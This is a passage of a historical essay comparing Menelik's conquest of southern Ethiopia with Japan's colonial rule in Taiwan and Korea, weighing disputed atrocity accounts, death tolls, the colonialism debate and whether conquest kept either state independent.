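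The soldiers and their families lived in fortified *katama*, which often grew into towns and spread Orthodox Christianity and the Amharic language. The government also banned the Oromo assemblies called *chaffe*, saying they might lead to disorder. In 1900 it banned pilgrimages to the Abba Muuda, an Oromo religious leader.

Northern civilians also moved south. Lozano Alonso cites Caulk's estimate that 200,000 to 300,000 northerners settled in Hararghe, the region around Harar, between 1888 and 1892. Famine was killing people in the north then, so many of the settlers were probably looking for food. The conquest allowed them to settle in Hararghe, which harmed the people already living there.

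### Slavery and the Arsi mutilations

Menelik partly banned slavery in 1889 but still allowed prisoners of war to be enslaved, and his own campaigns supplied such prisoners. Lozano Alonso calls him the country's largest slave owner.

The conquest also created new demand for slaves inside the empire. *Trading in Slaves in Bela-Shangul and Gumuz, Ethiopia* (1999) describes the trade on the north-western border after 1897. The emperor demanded tribute in slaves, ivory and gold from local Muslim warlords, who raided villages and neighbouring chiefdoms to meet the demand and for their own profit. The slaves worked in the palace at Addis Ababa and in the houses and on the farms of officials. This continued until the Italian occupation of 1935, long after Ethiopia had promised the League of Nations that it would end slavery.

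In Arsi, the most bitter dispute is about what happened after the defeat of September 1886. Tariku reviews the evidence in *The Annole Monument and Negus Menelik's Expedition towards Arsi*. The historian Abbas Haji, drawing on oral tradition, wrote in 1982 that Menelik and his uncle Darge had the hands of Arsi men and the breasts of Arsi women cut off. In a 2014 book he added that this happened a year after the battle, to people whom the victors had assembled on the pretext of making peace, and that soldiers tied the severed parts around the victims' necks. He thought there might have been more than a thousand victims. That same year, a monument showing a severed hand holding a severed breast went up at Anole, where people say the mutilations took place.

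Other historians, including Bahru Zewde and Getachew Haile, reject the story. They point out that no chronicle or traveller's account mentions the cutting of breasts, and ask why the army would have waited a year. They also argue that Darge and many of his men had Oromo ancestors or relatives and would not have treated the Arsi this way. Defenders of the monument reply that a French missionary recorded the mutilations at the time.

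The argument from ancestry is weak, because those same men had just fought several years of very bloody campaigns against the Arsi. Shewan troops did mutilate prisoners during the war, so the story is broadly plausible. The details of the gathering at Anole, including the number of victims, are much less certain. Tariku notes that Abbas's book cites no source for them.

### How many people died

Nobody counted the people of southern Ethiopia before or after the conquest, and the country's first national census was in 1984. The most quoted estimate comes from Martial de Salviac, the French missionary who recorded Arsi accounts of the 1886 battle. He thought the Oromo had fallen from 10 million in 1870 to 5 million in 1900. The sociologist Asafa Jalata used the same figures in his dissertation and, as Tariku reports it, blamed massacre and enslavement. Jalata later added famine and disease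 as causes. Alexander Bulatovich, a Russian officer who travelled with Menelik's armies, wrote that the conquest had destroyed more than half of the Oromo. But he first came to Ethiopia in 1896, ten years after the main Oromo campaigns and four years after the famine.

The famine makes these totals very hard to interpret. Rinderpest, a cattle disease that probably arrived with animals imported by Italy, killed around nine-tenths of the herds in the worst-hit areas from 1888. Farmers lost the oxen they ploughed with, and drought and locusts followed. By some estimates, a third of Ethiopia's people had died by 1892. If the Oromo lost the same share, famine and disease would explain about 3.3 million of the 5 million missing from de Salviac's figures. Both numbers are guesses. War also contributed to the famine deaths, because armies ate the grain and drove off the cattle of the people they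 conquered, who then had less to live on when the harvest failed.

Kaffa is a somewhat clearer case because Menelik's armies conquered it in 1897, after the famine. Ahmed (2021), in *A Historiography of the Conquest of Kaffa in 1897*, cites Margery Perham, Amnon Orent and Werner Lange, who say its population fell by one-third and link the fall to enslavement after the war.

According to oral tradition in Wolaita, 118,000 local people and 90,000 invaders died. The second figure is hardly credible, since it is close to the size of the whole army that Menelik brought to Adwa in 1896. Known battle deaths, such as the 6,000 or more Arsi who died on one day in 1886, are far too few to account for a loss of millions. The conquest probably killed a very large number of people, but nobody knows how many of the total died from violence.

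### Resistance and police rule in Taiwan

Japan's conquests are better documented, though mostly in Japanese records. Local officials in Taiwan declared a republic in May 1895 rather than accept the island's transfer from China to Japan, and Japanese troops took five months to reach the republic's last capital, Tainan. Fewer than 200 Japanese soldiers died in battle, and more than 4,600 died of disease. Guerrilla war continued for years. In June 1896 Japanese soldiers burned dozens of villages around Yunlin in reprisal for attacks.

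Goto Shinpei, who ran Taiwan's civil administration from 1898, offered guerrillas an amnesty and killed many of those who refused it. By his own count, the authorities killed 11,950 "bandits" between 1898 and 1902. Courts had sentenced only about 3,000 of them to death.

Goto then built a government around the police. He took over an old Chinese system, called *hoko* in Japanese, that made groups of about ten households responsible for each other's conduct. The police used it to collect information, enforce health rules and get roads built. His land survey, finished in 1905, roughly doubled the area on the tax registers and more than tripled the land tax. By then the colony no longer needed subsidies from Tokyo.

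Japan conquered the indigenous peoples of the mountains separately, partly for the camphor in their forests. It surrounded them with a line of guard posts, later reinforced with electrified wire, and moved the line inward. In 1914 it sent more than 10,000 soldiers, police and labourers against the Truku, who had perhaps 2,500 fighters. In 1930 Seediq men attacked a school sports day at Musha and killed 134 Japanese. Japan replied with artillery and aircraft, and about half of the roughly 1,200 people in the rebel villages died, many by suicide.

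### Korea from the guerrilla war to 1919

Japan disbanded the Korean army in August 1907, and many of its soldiers joined guerrilla bands known as Righteous Armies. The Japanese commander announced that he would punish whole villages for sheltering them. According to Japanese army records, almost 70,000 guerrillas took part in clashes in 1908, but fewer than 2,000 did in 1910. The same records list 17,779 Koreans and 136 Japanese killed between 1906 and 1911. This ratio of 130 to one suggests that many of the Korean dead were prisoners, villagers or barely armed guerrillas.

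After the annexation in 1910, military police governed much of the countryside. They could punish minor offences without a trial, and from 1912 the law allowed flogging for Koreans but not for Japanese.

On 1 March 1919 Korean activists declared independence in Seoul, and protests spread across the country. Most were peaceful at first. Troops and police fired on crowds, and in April soldiers killed more than twenty people at the village of Cheam-ri, most of them in a church that they then burned. The counts of the dead differ widely:

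| Who counted | Killed |
|---|---|
| Japanese authorities, 1919 | 553 |
| Pak Unsik, a Korean nationalist historian, 1920 | 7,509 |
| National Institute of Korean History, 2019 | 725 to 934 |

Pak worked in exile from incomplete reports. The institute used Japanese, missionary and other records. Those records may omit deaths in remote places, but the institute's total is still well above the official one.

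The protests won some concessions. Japan replaced the military police with civilian officers, abolished flogging and allowed newspapers in Korean. But it also increased the police from about 14,000 to about 20,000. Japan withdrew most of the new freedoms in the late 1930s, when it was at war with China. The government then pressed Koreans to take Japanese names and sent hundreds of thousands of them to work in Japanese mines and factories, many by force. The military also forced or tricked Korean and Taiwanese women into its brothels.

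### Who gained from growth

Both colonies grew richer. Public health measures and larger harvests helped raise life expectancy in Taiwan from under 30 years in 1906 to over 40 by the late 1930s. The economic historian Kim Nak-nyeon and his colleagues estimate that the Korean economy grew 3 to 4 per cent a year from 1911 to 1940, much faster than the population.

Huh Soo-youl, in *Development without Development* (2005), replies that most of this growth in Korea went to Japanese residents and companies. Japanese investors owned around nine-tenths of the capital in manufacturing companies by about 1940. Korean farmers grew more rice, but so much of it went to Japan that Koreans ate over a third less rice per person in the early 1930s than in the mid-1910s. Many ate cheaper millet from Manchuria instead.

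Historians also disagree about the Korean land survey of 1910–18. Older textbooks held that Japan used it to seize as much as 40 per cent of the country's land. Edwin Gragert (1994), in *Landownership under Colonial Rule*, compared land registers and found that the survey mostly confirmed existing owners. Japanese buyers gained more land later, when prices fell and indebted farmers had to sell. His findings make the survey look less like theft, but the farmers who had to sell in the 1930s still lost their land. Both colonies' economies grew, and ordinary Taiwanese probably benefited more than ordinary Koreans did, but neither people could decide how the gains were used.

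### Whether Menelik's expansion was colonialism

Historians of Ethiopia disagree more about what to call the events in the south than about what happened there. Tariku notes that writers on both sides accept that soldiers and lords took most of the land from the farmers and made them gabbar.

Those who call it colonialism emphasise the differences between conquerors and conquered in language, religion and power. Armed settlers lived off local labour, and the state suppressed local institutions. Menelik also presented himself to Europe in 1891 as a participant in the partition of Africa. Getahun Dilebo, quoted by Ahmed, called the process "imperial conquest and consolidation, not unification let alone reunification". Others qualify the word, as Addis Hiwot did when he wrote of "military-feudal-colonialism" to distinguish it from capitalist colonialism. Bonnie Holcomb and Sisai Ibssa called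 it "dependent colonialism" because it relied on European weapons and support.

Those who see Menelik's conquests as a reunification point to the fourteenth-century Christian kingdom, which took tribute from Damot, Enarya and other southern states. In their account, the Muslim invasion and the Oromo migrations of the sixteenth century broke these ties, and Menelik restored them. The ties were real, but they mostly involved tribute from states that kept their own rulers. They cannot justify placing soldiers over individual farmers, and Tariku accepts that Menelik also took lands no earlier emperor had held.

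A third group sees the conquests as ordinary state-building, like the unification of Germany and Italy in the same period. Its best evidence is that Oromo people fought for Menelik, from his general Gobana Dacche to common soldiers. The philosopher Messay Kebede adds that the empire had no colour bar and allowed intermarriage, and that southerners could rise by adopting the language and religion of the court. Northern peasants also owed labour to their lords, and Zewde (2023), in *Agricultural Corvée Labor in Ethiopia in the Nineteenth and Twentieth Centuries*, finds the colonial factor in such labour "practically non-existent". But northern farmers had inheritable rights to their land, and their lords usually shared their language. European empires also recruited local soldiers and promoted people who assimilated, so neither practice rules out colonialism.

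Dinka's position is the most convincing. He compares Ethiopian rule in Qellem directly with European colonies in Africa, but criticises Oromo nationalist history for describing only domination and united resistance. Both Ethiopian and European officials depended on local intermediaries who bargained for themselves, as the notables did in 1921.

The choice of word has political consequences. If the south was a colony, its peoples have a strong claim to self-determination, and the 1995 constitution gives every "nation, nationality and people" in Ethiopia a right to secede. If Menelik reunited an old country, that right looks like a threat to the country. *Neftenya* has become an insult for Amhara people in general, although Menelik's soldiers came from several peoples. In 2019 Shimelis Abdisa, the president of the Oromia region, caused an outcry by using the word in a speech about the old ruling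 class. Some critics of the Anole monument want it demolished, and Oromo writers call this an attempt to erase the memory of the victims.

In 2025 the government of Abiy Ahmed, the first Oromo prime minister, was fighting rebels on both sides of this argument. The Oromo Liberation Army wants self-determination for the Oromo, whom it considers colonised. The Amhara militias known as Fano say this view has encouraged attacks on Amhara civilians, many of whom live in the regions that Menelik conquered. Parliament had set up a National Dialogue Commission to seek agreement on the country's most basic disputes, and in February 2025 it extended the commission's work into 2026.

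## Whether conquest kept Japan and Ethiopia independent

The peoples of southern Ethiopia, Taiwan and Korea lost land, labour and lives to these conquests. It is less clear that Japan and Ethiopia needed the conquests to stay independent. Even if conquest helped at first, it may not have been enough to keep the two states safe.

### Japan before it had colonies

Japan took Taiwan in 1895, four decades after Perry's ships arrived. For most of that time it was much weaker than the powers it feared, yet none of them tried to divide it. Russia came closest in 1861, when the warship *Posadnik* anchored at Tsushima and its crew went ashore, put up buildings and demanded a lease. The shogunate could not make them leave. British warships arrived in August, and the Russians left the next month. Britain intervened because it did not want a Russian base there, and Japan's own possessions did not affect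 the outcome.

Japan then armed itself without colonial money. According to *The Meiji Generation*, its navy grew from 19 warships in 1882 to 31 in 1894, while the government avoided foreign wars to protect its reforms. Farmers paid for much of the buildup through a land tax introduced in 1873. Britain also agreed to revise its treaty before Japan had won a battle against China.

Japan did expand in these years, but closer to home. Besides annexing the Ryukyus, it took full control of Hokkaido, the homeland of the Ainu. The government set up a colonisation office in 1869, treated Ainu land as ownerless and gave it to settlers. Some of these were soldier-farmers who were meant to guard the island against Russia. Hokkaido is the strongest example of early expansion that may have protected Japan, though Russia made no serious attempt to take the island and Japanese lords had already held its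 southern tip for centuries.

The war of 1894–95 made Japan stronger mainly because China had to pay it an indemnity. This came to 230 million taels of silver, or about 360 million yen, roughly four times the Japanese government's annual spending before the war. Most of the money went to the army and navy, and it helped buy the battleships that Japan used against Russia in 1904. Japan could have collected the indemnity without keeping Taiwan. Japan needed the ships partly because its victory had drawn Russia into southern Manchuria.

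### Siam gave up land and survived

Siam, now Thailand, faced Britain in Burma and Malaya and France in Indochina. It signed an unequal treaty with Britain in 1855 that capped import duties at 3 per cent and set up consular courts. In 1867 it gave up its claim to most of Cambodia. In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam surrendered the Lao lands east of the Mekong. It ceded more land to France in 1904 and 1907, and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return for the 1907 and 1909 cessions, it recovered part of its jurisdiction over foreigners.

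These losses did not lead to the partition of central Siam. In 1896 Britain and France each promised not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya, the river on which Bangkok stands, without the other's consent. Britain wanted a buffer between its empire and the French one, and British firms already handled much of Siam's trade. Poland's neighbours had settled their rivalry by dividing Poland, but Britain and France found it more useful to leave central Siam alone.

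Siam's rulers did subjugate weaker peoples, though. From the 1890s they replaced the tributary princes of the north, the Lao north-east and the Malay south with officials from Bangkok. In 1902 government troops killed a few hundred followers of rebel holy men in the north-east, and officials arrested the raja of Patani. The historian Thongchai Winichakul argued in *Siam Mapped* (1994) that Bangkok had been competing with France for the Lao lands, which had never clearly belonged to Siam.

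So Siam is not an example of survival without domination, but it shows that a state could survive while losing territory, as long as the two strongest powers nearby preferred a buffer to a common border. Japan had a similar advantage in 1861. Ethiopia could not count on that advantage, because Britain and France had accepted Italy's claim to a protectorate.

### Ethiopia without the south

Menelik's conquests matter more to this question than Japan's, because most of them came before the battle that saved his country. They gave him soldiers and money for rifles.

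Lozano Alonso's list of commanders at Adwa allows a rough estimate of the army Ethiopia could have raised without the conquered provinces. Commanders from Tigray, Gojjam, Wollo and other northern provinces brought 58,000 of the 139,000 men listed, and Makonnen brought 25,000 from Harar. The other 56,000 served under Menelik, his wife Taytu and the commander of his vanguard, and included both Shewans and men from the conquered provinces. If half of these 56,000 were Shewans, and all of Makonnen's men are excluded, 86,000 remain. Lozano Alonso's overall total for the army is lower than the sum of the list, at about 100,000, and scaling down in proportion leaves about 62,000 men.

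That is still three times the Italian force, and more than the 50,000 troops General Baratieri expected to meet when he advanced. The assumption that half the central troops were Shewans is a guess, and it may be too low, because Shewa had many Oromo subjects before Menelik's conquests. In 1840 only about one million of its 2.5 million people were Orthodox Amhara. Leaving out all of Makonnen's men also exaggerates the loss, since some were settlers from the north who could have fought under another commander.

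Rifles would have been harder to replace. Yohannes had captured 20,000 modern Remingtons and 30 cannon from Egypt in 1875–76, so the northern lords had a stock of weapons that did not depend on southern ivory. Italy supplied many more rifles. But Menelik had to pay the French dealers, and without the south he could have bought far less from them. Russia would not have made up the difference. Lozano Alonso describes its support as only diplomatic and mentions up to seven Russian assistants whom Menelik hired to train his army, although some accounts credit Russia with a large gift of rifles.

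Ethiopia also had advantages that did not depend on conquest. Its mountains had helped defeat the Egyptians, and they broke up Baratieri's columns during the night march to Adwa. Menelik's spies discovered the Italian plan, and he placed his men on the hills in time. Baratieri could have waited. Menelik's army had run short of food at Mekelle, and by the end of February it was so short again that it would soon have had to leave. Extra soldiers from the south helped in battle but made the food shortage worse.

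Perhaps the south helped Menelik most politically. It made him so much richer than the other lords that they accepted him as emperor and marched with him, including the king of Gojjam, whom he had beaten at Embabo. Italy had hoped to turn the lords against each other. If it had succeeded, it might have conquered Ethiopia one province at a time.

Yohannes, however, had united enough of the lords to defeat Egypt twice without the southern conquests. He later led 80,000 men against the Italian fort at Saati, near the coast, and the Italians refused to fight him in the open. He had to withdraw because Sudanese Mahdists had sacked Gondar and because he heard that Menelik and the king of Gojjam might be plotting against him. Menelik's growing power therefore helped Italy keep its foothold on the Red Sea, though it later helped Ethiopia defeat Italy. Conquering the south probably improved Ethiopia's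 chances in 1896 a good deal, but a northern emperor with a loyal Shewa might have won too.

### Egypt expanded and lost its independence

Ismail, who ruled Egypt from 1863 to 1879, tried much of what Japan and Ethiopia tried. His grandfather had conquered the northern Sudan. Ismail obtained the Red Sea ports of Suakin and Massawa from the Ottoman sultan, sent the British explorer Samuel Baker to annex the upper Nile, took Darfur in 1874 and occupied Zeila and Harar in 1875. He hired European and American officers and presented his advance up the Nile as a campaign against the slave trade. He is supposed to have said that "my country is no longer in Africa". Fukuzawa argued for something similar in Japan a few years later.

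Then Ismail attacked Ethiopia. In November 1875 Yohannes's army destroyed an Egyptian column of 2,000 to 3,000 men at Gundet. Ismail sent a much larger force, which Yohannes defeated at Gura in March 1876. Ismail had also sold his shares in the Suez Canal to Britain for £4 million in November 1875 because he could not pay his creditors, and in April 1876 he stopped paying them.

Egypt's debt had risen from about £3 million in 1863 to more than £90 million, mostly because Ismail borrowed on bad terms to build canals, railways and palaces, and because cotton prices fell after the American Civil War. The wars were a smaller cause of the bankruptcy, but expansion still helped to ruin him. It cost money just as his credit was running out, and taxes from the new provinces did not cover the cost of their garrisons. The defeats also discredited the army and angered Egyptian officers, among them Ahmad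 Urabi, who came home from the Ethiopian campaign furious at how his superiors had run it.

British and French controllers took charge of Egypt's finances and cut military spending. In 1879 the government put about 2,500 officers on half pay, and they rioted. Urabi led a nationalist movement in 1881–82 that demanded a constitution and an end to foreign control. Britain, worried about the canal and the debt, bombarded Alexandria in July 1882, defeated Urabi's army in September and occupied the country.

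Egypt had to abandon most of its new empire within a few years, and its enemies and rivals benefited. Yohannes kept the captured rifles, Italy took Massawa, and Menelik conquered Harar.

Samori Toure, who built an empire in West Africa, used a method closer to Menelik's. He conquered his neighbours, sold captives and gold to buy horses and breech-loading rifles, and had his smiths copy the rifles. He fought France on and off from 1882, and when the French pushed him out of his original lands, he conquered new ones further east. Many of his weapons came through the British colony of Sierra Leone, but Britain restricted that trade in the 1890s, while French dealers were still selling to Menelik. France captured Samori in 1898 and exiled him to Gabon.

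Anyone who studies only Japan and Ethiopia will overrate conquest, because that leaves out the states that conquered their neighbours and fell anyway.

### Italy's second invasion of Ethiopia

Ethiopia's victory at Adwa protected it for 39 years. After the battle, Menelik did not try to drive the Italians out of Eritrea, although his general Alula urged him to march on Massawa. According to Lozano Alonso, Menelik doubted that his army could take the fortified positions there and feared that Italy would return for revenge.

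Italy invaded again in October 1935. Mussolini sent several hundred thousand soldiers with tanks, hundreds of aircraft and mustard gas. Ethiopia had about a dozen aircraft. Italy won the last large battle, at Maychew, on 31 March 1936, and entered Addis Ababa on 5 May. Southern ivory and coffee had paid for Remington rifles in the 1880s, but the south could not pay for a modern air force. Much of what southern farmers produced under the neftenya system had also gone to support soldiers and officials, which left little for industry.

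By then Ethiopia's conquests had also become an argument against it. Ethiopia had joined the League of Nations in 1923, which should have protected it as a recognised state. In September 1935 Italy gave the League a long memorandum accusing Ethiopia of slavery and of oppressing the peoples it had conquered. Much of this was true, but Italy was using it to justify conquering Ethiopia.

In December the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, drew up a secret plan to end the war. Italy would get land in Tigray and the Ogaden, and exclusive rights to settle and do business across much of the south. Ethiopia would keep a smaller core and gain a port. Newspapers published the plan, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned. Britain and France officially opposed the invasion, but they had been ready to compensate Italy with Menelik's conquests.

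Italy also appealed to the peoples Ethiopia had conquered. It promised to free them from Amhara rule, abolished slavery and gabbar dues, and made the south-west a separate province called Galla-Sidamo. Many farmers seem to have welcomed the end of their obligations. Lozano Alonso calls the policy divide and rule. But Italian law classed both Oromo and Amhara as natives, with fewer rights than Italians. Italy never won the full support of the peoples it claimed to favour. In 1936 a group of western Oromo leaders asked for a British mandate, which suggests they wanted neither Italian rule nor rule from Addis Ababa.

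Southern resentment made the occupation easier, but it did not decide the war. Italy won the main battles in the north with artillery, aircraft and gas. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941, and Haile Selassie regained his throne and the south.

### Japan's expansion after 1931

Japan's empire harmed its security much more directly. In September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria blew up a section of their own railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese and used the explosion as an excuse to occupy the region. Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, one of the planners, wanted Manchuria as a source of raw materials and a position from which to face the Soviet Union.

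Like Korea before it, Manchuria gave Japan a new border to defend. The Japanese army estimated that Soviet forces in the Far East grew from six divisions in 1931 to thirty in 1939. Japanese commanders also tried to turn northern China into a buffer for Manchuria, and in July 1937 a clash near Beijing became a full-scale war. Japan captured the main cities but could not make the Chinese government surrender.

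The war used up the materials the empire was supposed to provide. Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil. Japan could leave China or find oil elsewhere. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded South-East Asia, where the Dutch East Indies had large oilfields.

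Japan surrendered in August 1945, after American bombing, two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion of Manchuria. About three million Japanese had died. Estimates of Chinese deaths run from ten to twenty million. Japan lost Korea, Taiwan, Manchuria and its Pacific islands. Allied forces under American command occupied Japan itself until 1952, the kind of outcome Yamagata had wanted to prevent by controlling the area outside Japan's borders.

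This outcome was not inevitable in 1895 or even in 1910. Japanese governments chose several times between stopping and going further, and some leaders urged restraint. Ito Hirobumi, for example, objected in 1906 to the army's hold on Manchuria. But the earlier conquests made the later ones easier to argue for. By 1931 Japan had a garrison, a railway and investments in Manchuria, and officers said they could not defend Japan's border in Korea without Manchuria.

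*The Meiji Generation* treats Japan's wars from 1894 to 1945 as one effort to contain Russia and then communism. It says that Japan achieved its goals in the first two wars, but that the third destroyed the empire. After 1945, Japan became one of the richest countries in the world without colonies, but it had American protection and a fairly open world economy. It could not have counted on either in the 1930s, when other countries were raising tariffs.

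### Research on conquest and security

Political scientists have studied many more countries, some to learn whether conquest makes a state richer and others to learn whether it makes a state safer.

Liberman (1993), in *The Spoils of Conquest*, argued that conquest can make a state richer. He found that ruthless invaders could suppress opposition and force a defeated industrial society to cooperate, whereas many scholars had believed that nationalist resistance would cost the occupier of a modern nation more than it gained. In a later book he compared the German occupations of western Europe in both world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire before 1945 and the Soviet sphere after 1945. Occupiers had more to take from industrial societies and better means of repressing them. Conquest yielded less when the territory was poor, when the occupier held back from using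 force, or when it needed results too quickly.

Liberman's argument fits Japan's colonies only in part. Taiwan stopped needing subsidies within about ten years, but Korea received money from Tokyo for most of the colonial period. Japan also invested heavily in Manchurian mines and steelworks, then started a larger war before it could get the full benefit. Southern Ethiopia had no industry, and its conquerors profited from ivory and coffee. But a profitable conquest can still leave the conqueror in more danger, because other states have more reason to fear a state that has become stronger.

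This danger is central to the work of Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He studied Germany, interwar Japan, Victorian Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and concluded that great powers often harmed themselves because they believed they could be secure only by expanding. He found three assumptions behind this belief:

- Each conquest adds to a state's strength, and each loss leads to others.
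- Attacking is easier and cheaper than defending.
- Threats make other countries give way instead of uniting against the state that makes them.

Snyder traced the belief to domestic politics. Armies, industries and officials each wanted some part of an expansionist programme, so they supported each other's demands and told the public that national survival depended on the whole programme. Many came to believe it themselves. One of his examples is Ishiwara, who decided in the early 1920s that war with the United States was certain because Americans were so greedy. Yet his plan required them to do nothing while Japan conquered, piece by piece, the resources it needed to fight them. Snyder found that Japan wanted to become self-sufficient but that each advance left this goal out of reach. In a later essay, *Imperial Temptations*, he contrasted Japan with Britain, which pulled back around 1900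 when its policies were getting it into trouble.

John Mearsheimer, the best-known defender of the opposite view, argues that each state has good reason to gain as much power as it can, because no world government protects states from each other and none can be sure what the others intend. He said in an interview that he developed this theory because other realists, including Snyder, thought that war hardly ever pays, which he thought did not match how states had behaved (*Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer 2006). He says his theory predicts behaviour like imperial Japan's attempt to dominate its region. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) also cites Bismarck, whose three wars between 1864 and 1870 turned Prussia into a stronger German state.

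Mearsheimer's fullest evidence is in his 2001 book, which covers six great powers, including Japan from 1868 to 1945. *Mearsheimer's World* (Glenn Snyder, 2002) summarises the book's answer to the objection that Germany and Japan ended in ruins, which is that they took calculated risks that could have succeeded, because states struggle to form an alliance against an aggressor in time. Snyder, who is not the Jack Snyder who wrote *Myths of Empire*, thinks the choice of cases helps the theory, because Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union were about as aggressive a group as anyone could find. He also objects that the theory becomes impossible to disprove if it treats every peaceful state as one waiting for its chance.

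The two sides disagree most clearly about 1941. *A Calculus of Power*, Gowan's review of the same book, reports Mearsheimer's view that the United States had put "massive coercive pressure" on Japan to reduce it to a second-rate power, which led to Pearl Harbor. That pressure was largely a response to Japan's war in China and its move into Indochina, and Japan could have escaped it by withdrawing. It would have lost much of its empire, but probably not its independence. In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok criticises Mearsheimer for assuming that states value survival above everything else. Japan's leaders in 1941 illustrate the problem, because they risked their state's survival to keep what it had conquered.

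Mearsheimer is more convincing on why states expand than on whether expansion makes them safer. He writes (2025) that leaders tend to choose war if they think their security requires it, even when doing so breaks international law. Yamagata and Menelik both fit this description. But leaders can be wrong about what their security requires. In the 2006 interview, Mearsheimer conceded that his opponents might have "a good normative theory", meaning a good guide to how states ought to act.

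This research is mainly about great powers, and neither Japan in 1890 nor Ethiopia at any time was one. This matters because Jack Snyder's warning depends on other strong states reacting. The Arsi and the people of Kaffa had no powerful ally, and no European government was willing to fight Menelik for their land. The powers likewise accepted Japan's hold on Taiwan and Korea. But they had made Japan give up Liaodong, and the United States reacted much more strongly when Japan moved into Indochina in 1941. Conquest didn't provoke stronger states when nobody would defend the people being conquered, but it did once the conqueror reached something a stronger state wanted.

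## People who joined a stronger conqueror

Japan and Menelik took most of their new land with their own armies and governed it themselves. Other threatened rulers were too weak for that and became junior partners of a stronger conqueror.

A state that conquers for itself gains revenue and soldiers that it can use against anyone, including the powers it fears. If it joins a stronger conqueror as a junior partner, it strengthens its most dangerous neighbour and keeps its own land or rank only as long as the conqueror honours its promise. Joining is still attractive because it doesn't require an army that could beat the conqueror, and the partner may avoid being the next victim.

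Until 1889, Menelik was somewhere between an independent ruler and a junior partner, because he still paid tribute to Emperor Yohannes. But Yohannes could not take away Menelik's army or supply of guns, and a junior partner usually has much less to fall back on.

### Jimma

Jimma was a rich Muslim Oromo kingdom in the Gibe region. The anthropologist Herbert Lewis interviewed men there in 1959–60 who remembered the monarchy. *Navigating Oromo Political Culture and Values Since 1958* (Lewis, 2025) describes a centralised state whose king controlled the army and taxes and could appoint and dismiss governors. Abba Jifar II ruled Jimma from the late 1870s.

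He had good reason to fear Menelik. European travellers thought he was unlikely to keep his kingdom for long, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia. It reports that his mother, Gumiti, advised him to submit, and that he urged neighbouring kings to do the same. Four of them, the rulers of Limmu-Enarea, Guma, Gomma and Gera, resisted and lost their kingdoms. Menelik's troops used Limmu-Enarea as a garrison centre for many years.

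Encyclopaedia Africana's *Aba Jefar II* dates Jimma's lasting agreement with Menelik to 1884, though Jimma had first paid tribute earlier. Abba Jifar promised an annual tribute and help against other southern states, and Menelik recognised Jimma's right to govern itself. Jimma's soldiers then helped Menelik conquer Kullo in 1889, Wolayta in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897.

Menelik largely kept his side of the agreement. No soldier-settlers occupied Jimma, and it grew rich from trade. It also took territory from Janjero, its eastern neighbour, and for a while Menelik let Abba Jifar govern both Janjero and Gera.

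The arrangement was expensive. In 1928 Jimma paid 87,000 thalers in tribute and another 15,000 for the army, according to Surf Wiki. That was more than all of Menelik's subject provinces together paid in coin in 1886, when a thaler may have bought more.

Submission to Menelik also divided Jimma's ruling family. Abba Jifar's brother and many nobles joined Hassan Enjamo, who was leading a Muslim resistance movement in Hadiya. In one Oromo oral account, Menelik suspected Abba Jifar of hiding Hassan after his defeat and imprisoned Abba Jifar at Ankober for six months. One of Abba Jifar's officers arrived with the tribute, called Menelik a brigand to his face and pledged his own life that Abba Jifar was innocent, and Menelik released him. The speeches are probably invented, but the people who told this story did not think submission had made Abba Jifar safe.

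Abba Jifar stayed in power until he died in 1932, 48 years after the agreement and 19 years after Menelik's death. By then Haile Selassie was ending the special status of Jimma, Gojjam and Tigray and sending them governors from Shewa.

### Wolayta

King Tona of Wolayta was married to one of Abba Jifar's daughters. Earlier kings of Wolayta had paid tribute to Shewa, but Tona refused. In 1894 Menelik marched to his border and offered to spare the kingdom if he paid. Tona refused again, and his men, fighting from behind trenches and earthworks, stopped the first assault. Menelik's army eventually forced him out of his stronghold, and he was caught between that army and Oromo troops sent by Abba Jifar.

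Wolayta's people suffered terribly in the war and later lived under the gabbar system. Tona did better. Menelik had him baptised, made him governor of his former kingdom and later used him in other campaigns. So the king who refused ended up in a position somewhat like Abba Jifar's, with less freedom. The difference was much greater for their subjects, because farmers in Jimma paid for the tribute through their king's taxes but did not also have to keep a soldier's household.

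### Gobana Dacche and Jote Tullu

Gobana Dacche, the Oromo general who conquered much of the west for Menelik, was a Shewan subject with no kingdom to protect, so ambition explains his service better than fear does. Lozano Alonso writes that Menelik sent him to the Gibe region when a Gojjam commander named Gereso was already operating there. Gobana had supporters among several Oromo clans and won over some rulers by negotiation. In October 1888 he and one of these allies, Moroda Bekere, defeated a Mahdist invasion from Sudan at Gute Dili. He also led repeated campaigns against Hassan Enjamo.

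No treaty set out Gobana's reward, but Menelik made him a *ras*, one of the highest ranks in the kingdom, and married his own daughter to Gobana's son. Menelik raised the couple's son at court as a possible heir, but the boy's dwarfism ruled him out. Gobana died in July 1889, a few months after Menelik became emperor, so his position was never tested in peacetime. His family remained important. *Ras Gobana*, an admiring essay by Borago (2015), notes that his grandson Abebe Aregai led resistance to the Italian occupation in the 1930s and later became minister of defence.

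Gobana's family prospered while many of the Oromo he had conquered became gabbar. One Oromo song compares him to the handle of an axe, which is made of wood and helps to cut down trees. Others remember him as a founder of modern Ethiopia. *Christian Patriot or Oromo Traitor?* (Yates 2013) examines how people have used these memories to support different ideas of the Ethiopian state. In the story of Abba Jifar's imprisonment, the officer asks Menelik whether his master, Abba Jifar, is like Gobana and has eaten dry bread in Menelik's house. The storyteller sees Gobana as a servant, whereas Abba Jifar was a king who had made a bargain.

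Dinka recounts that Jote Tullu, the Oromo ruler of Qellem, first asked the Mahdists for help against local rivals. They helped him, then demanded poll taxes, strict observance of Islamic law and more tribute. Jote attacked them, lost and fled. In about 1886 he turned to Gobana, who drove the Mahdists out with his army and made Jote governor of the whole province. In return, Jote agreed to pay tribute, become an Orthodox Christian and support the church.

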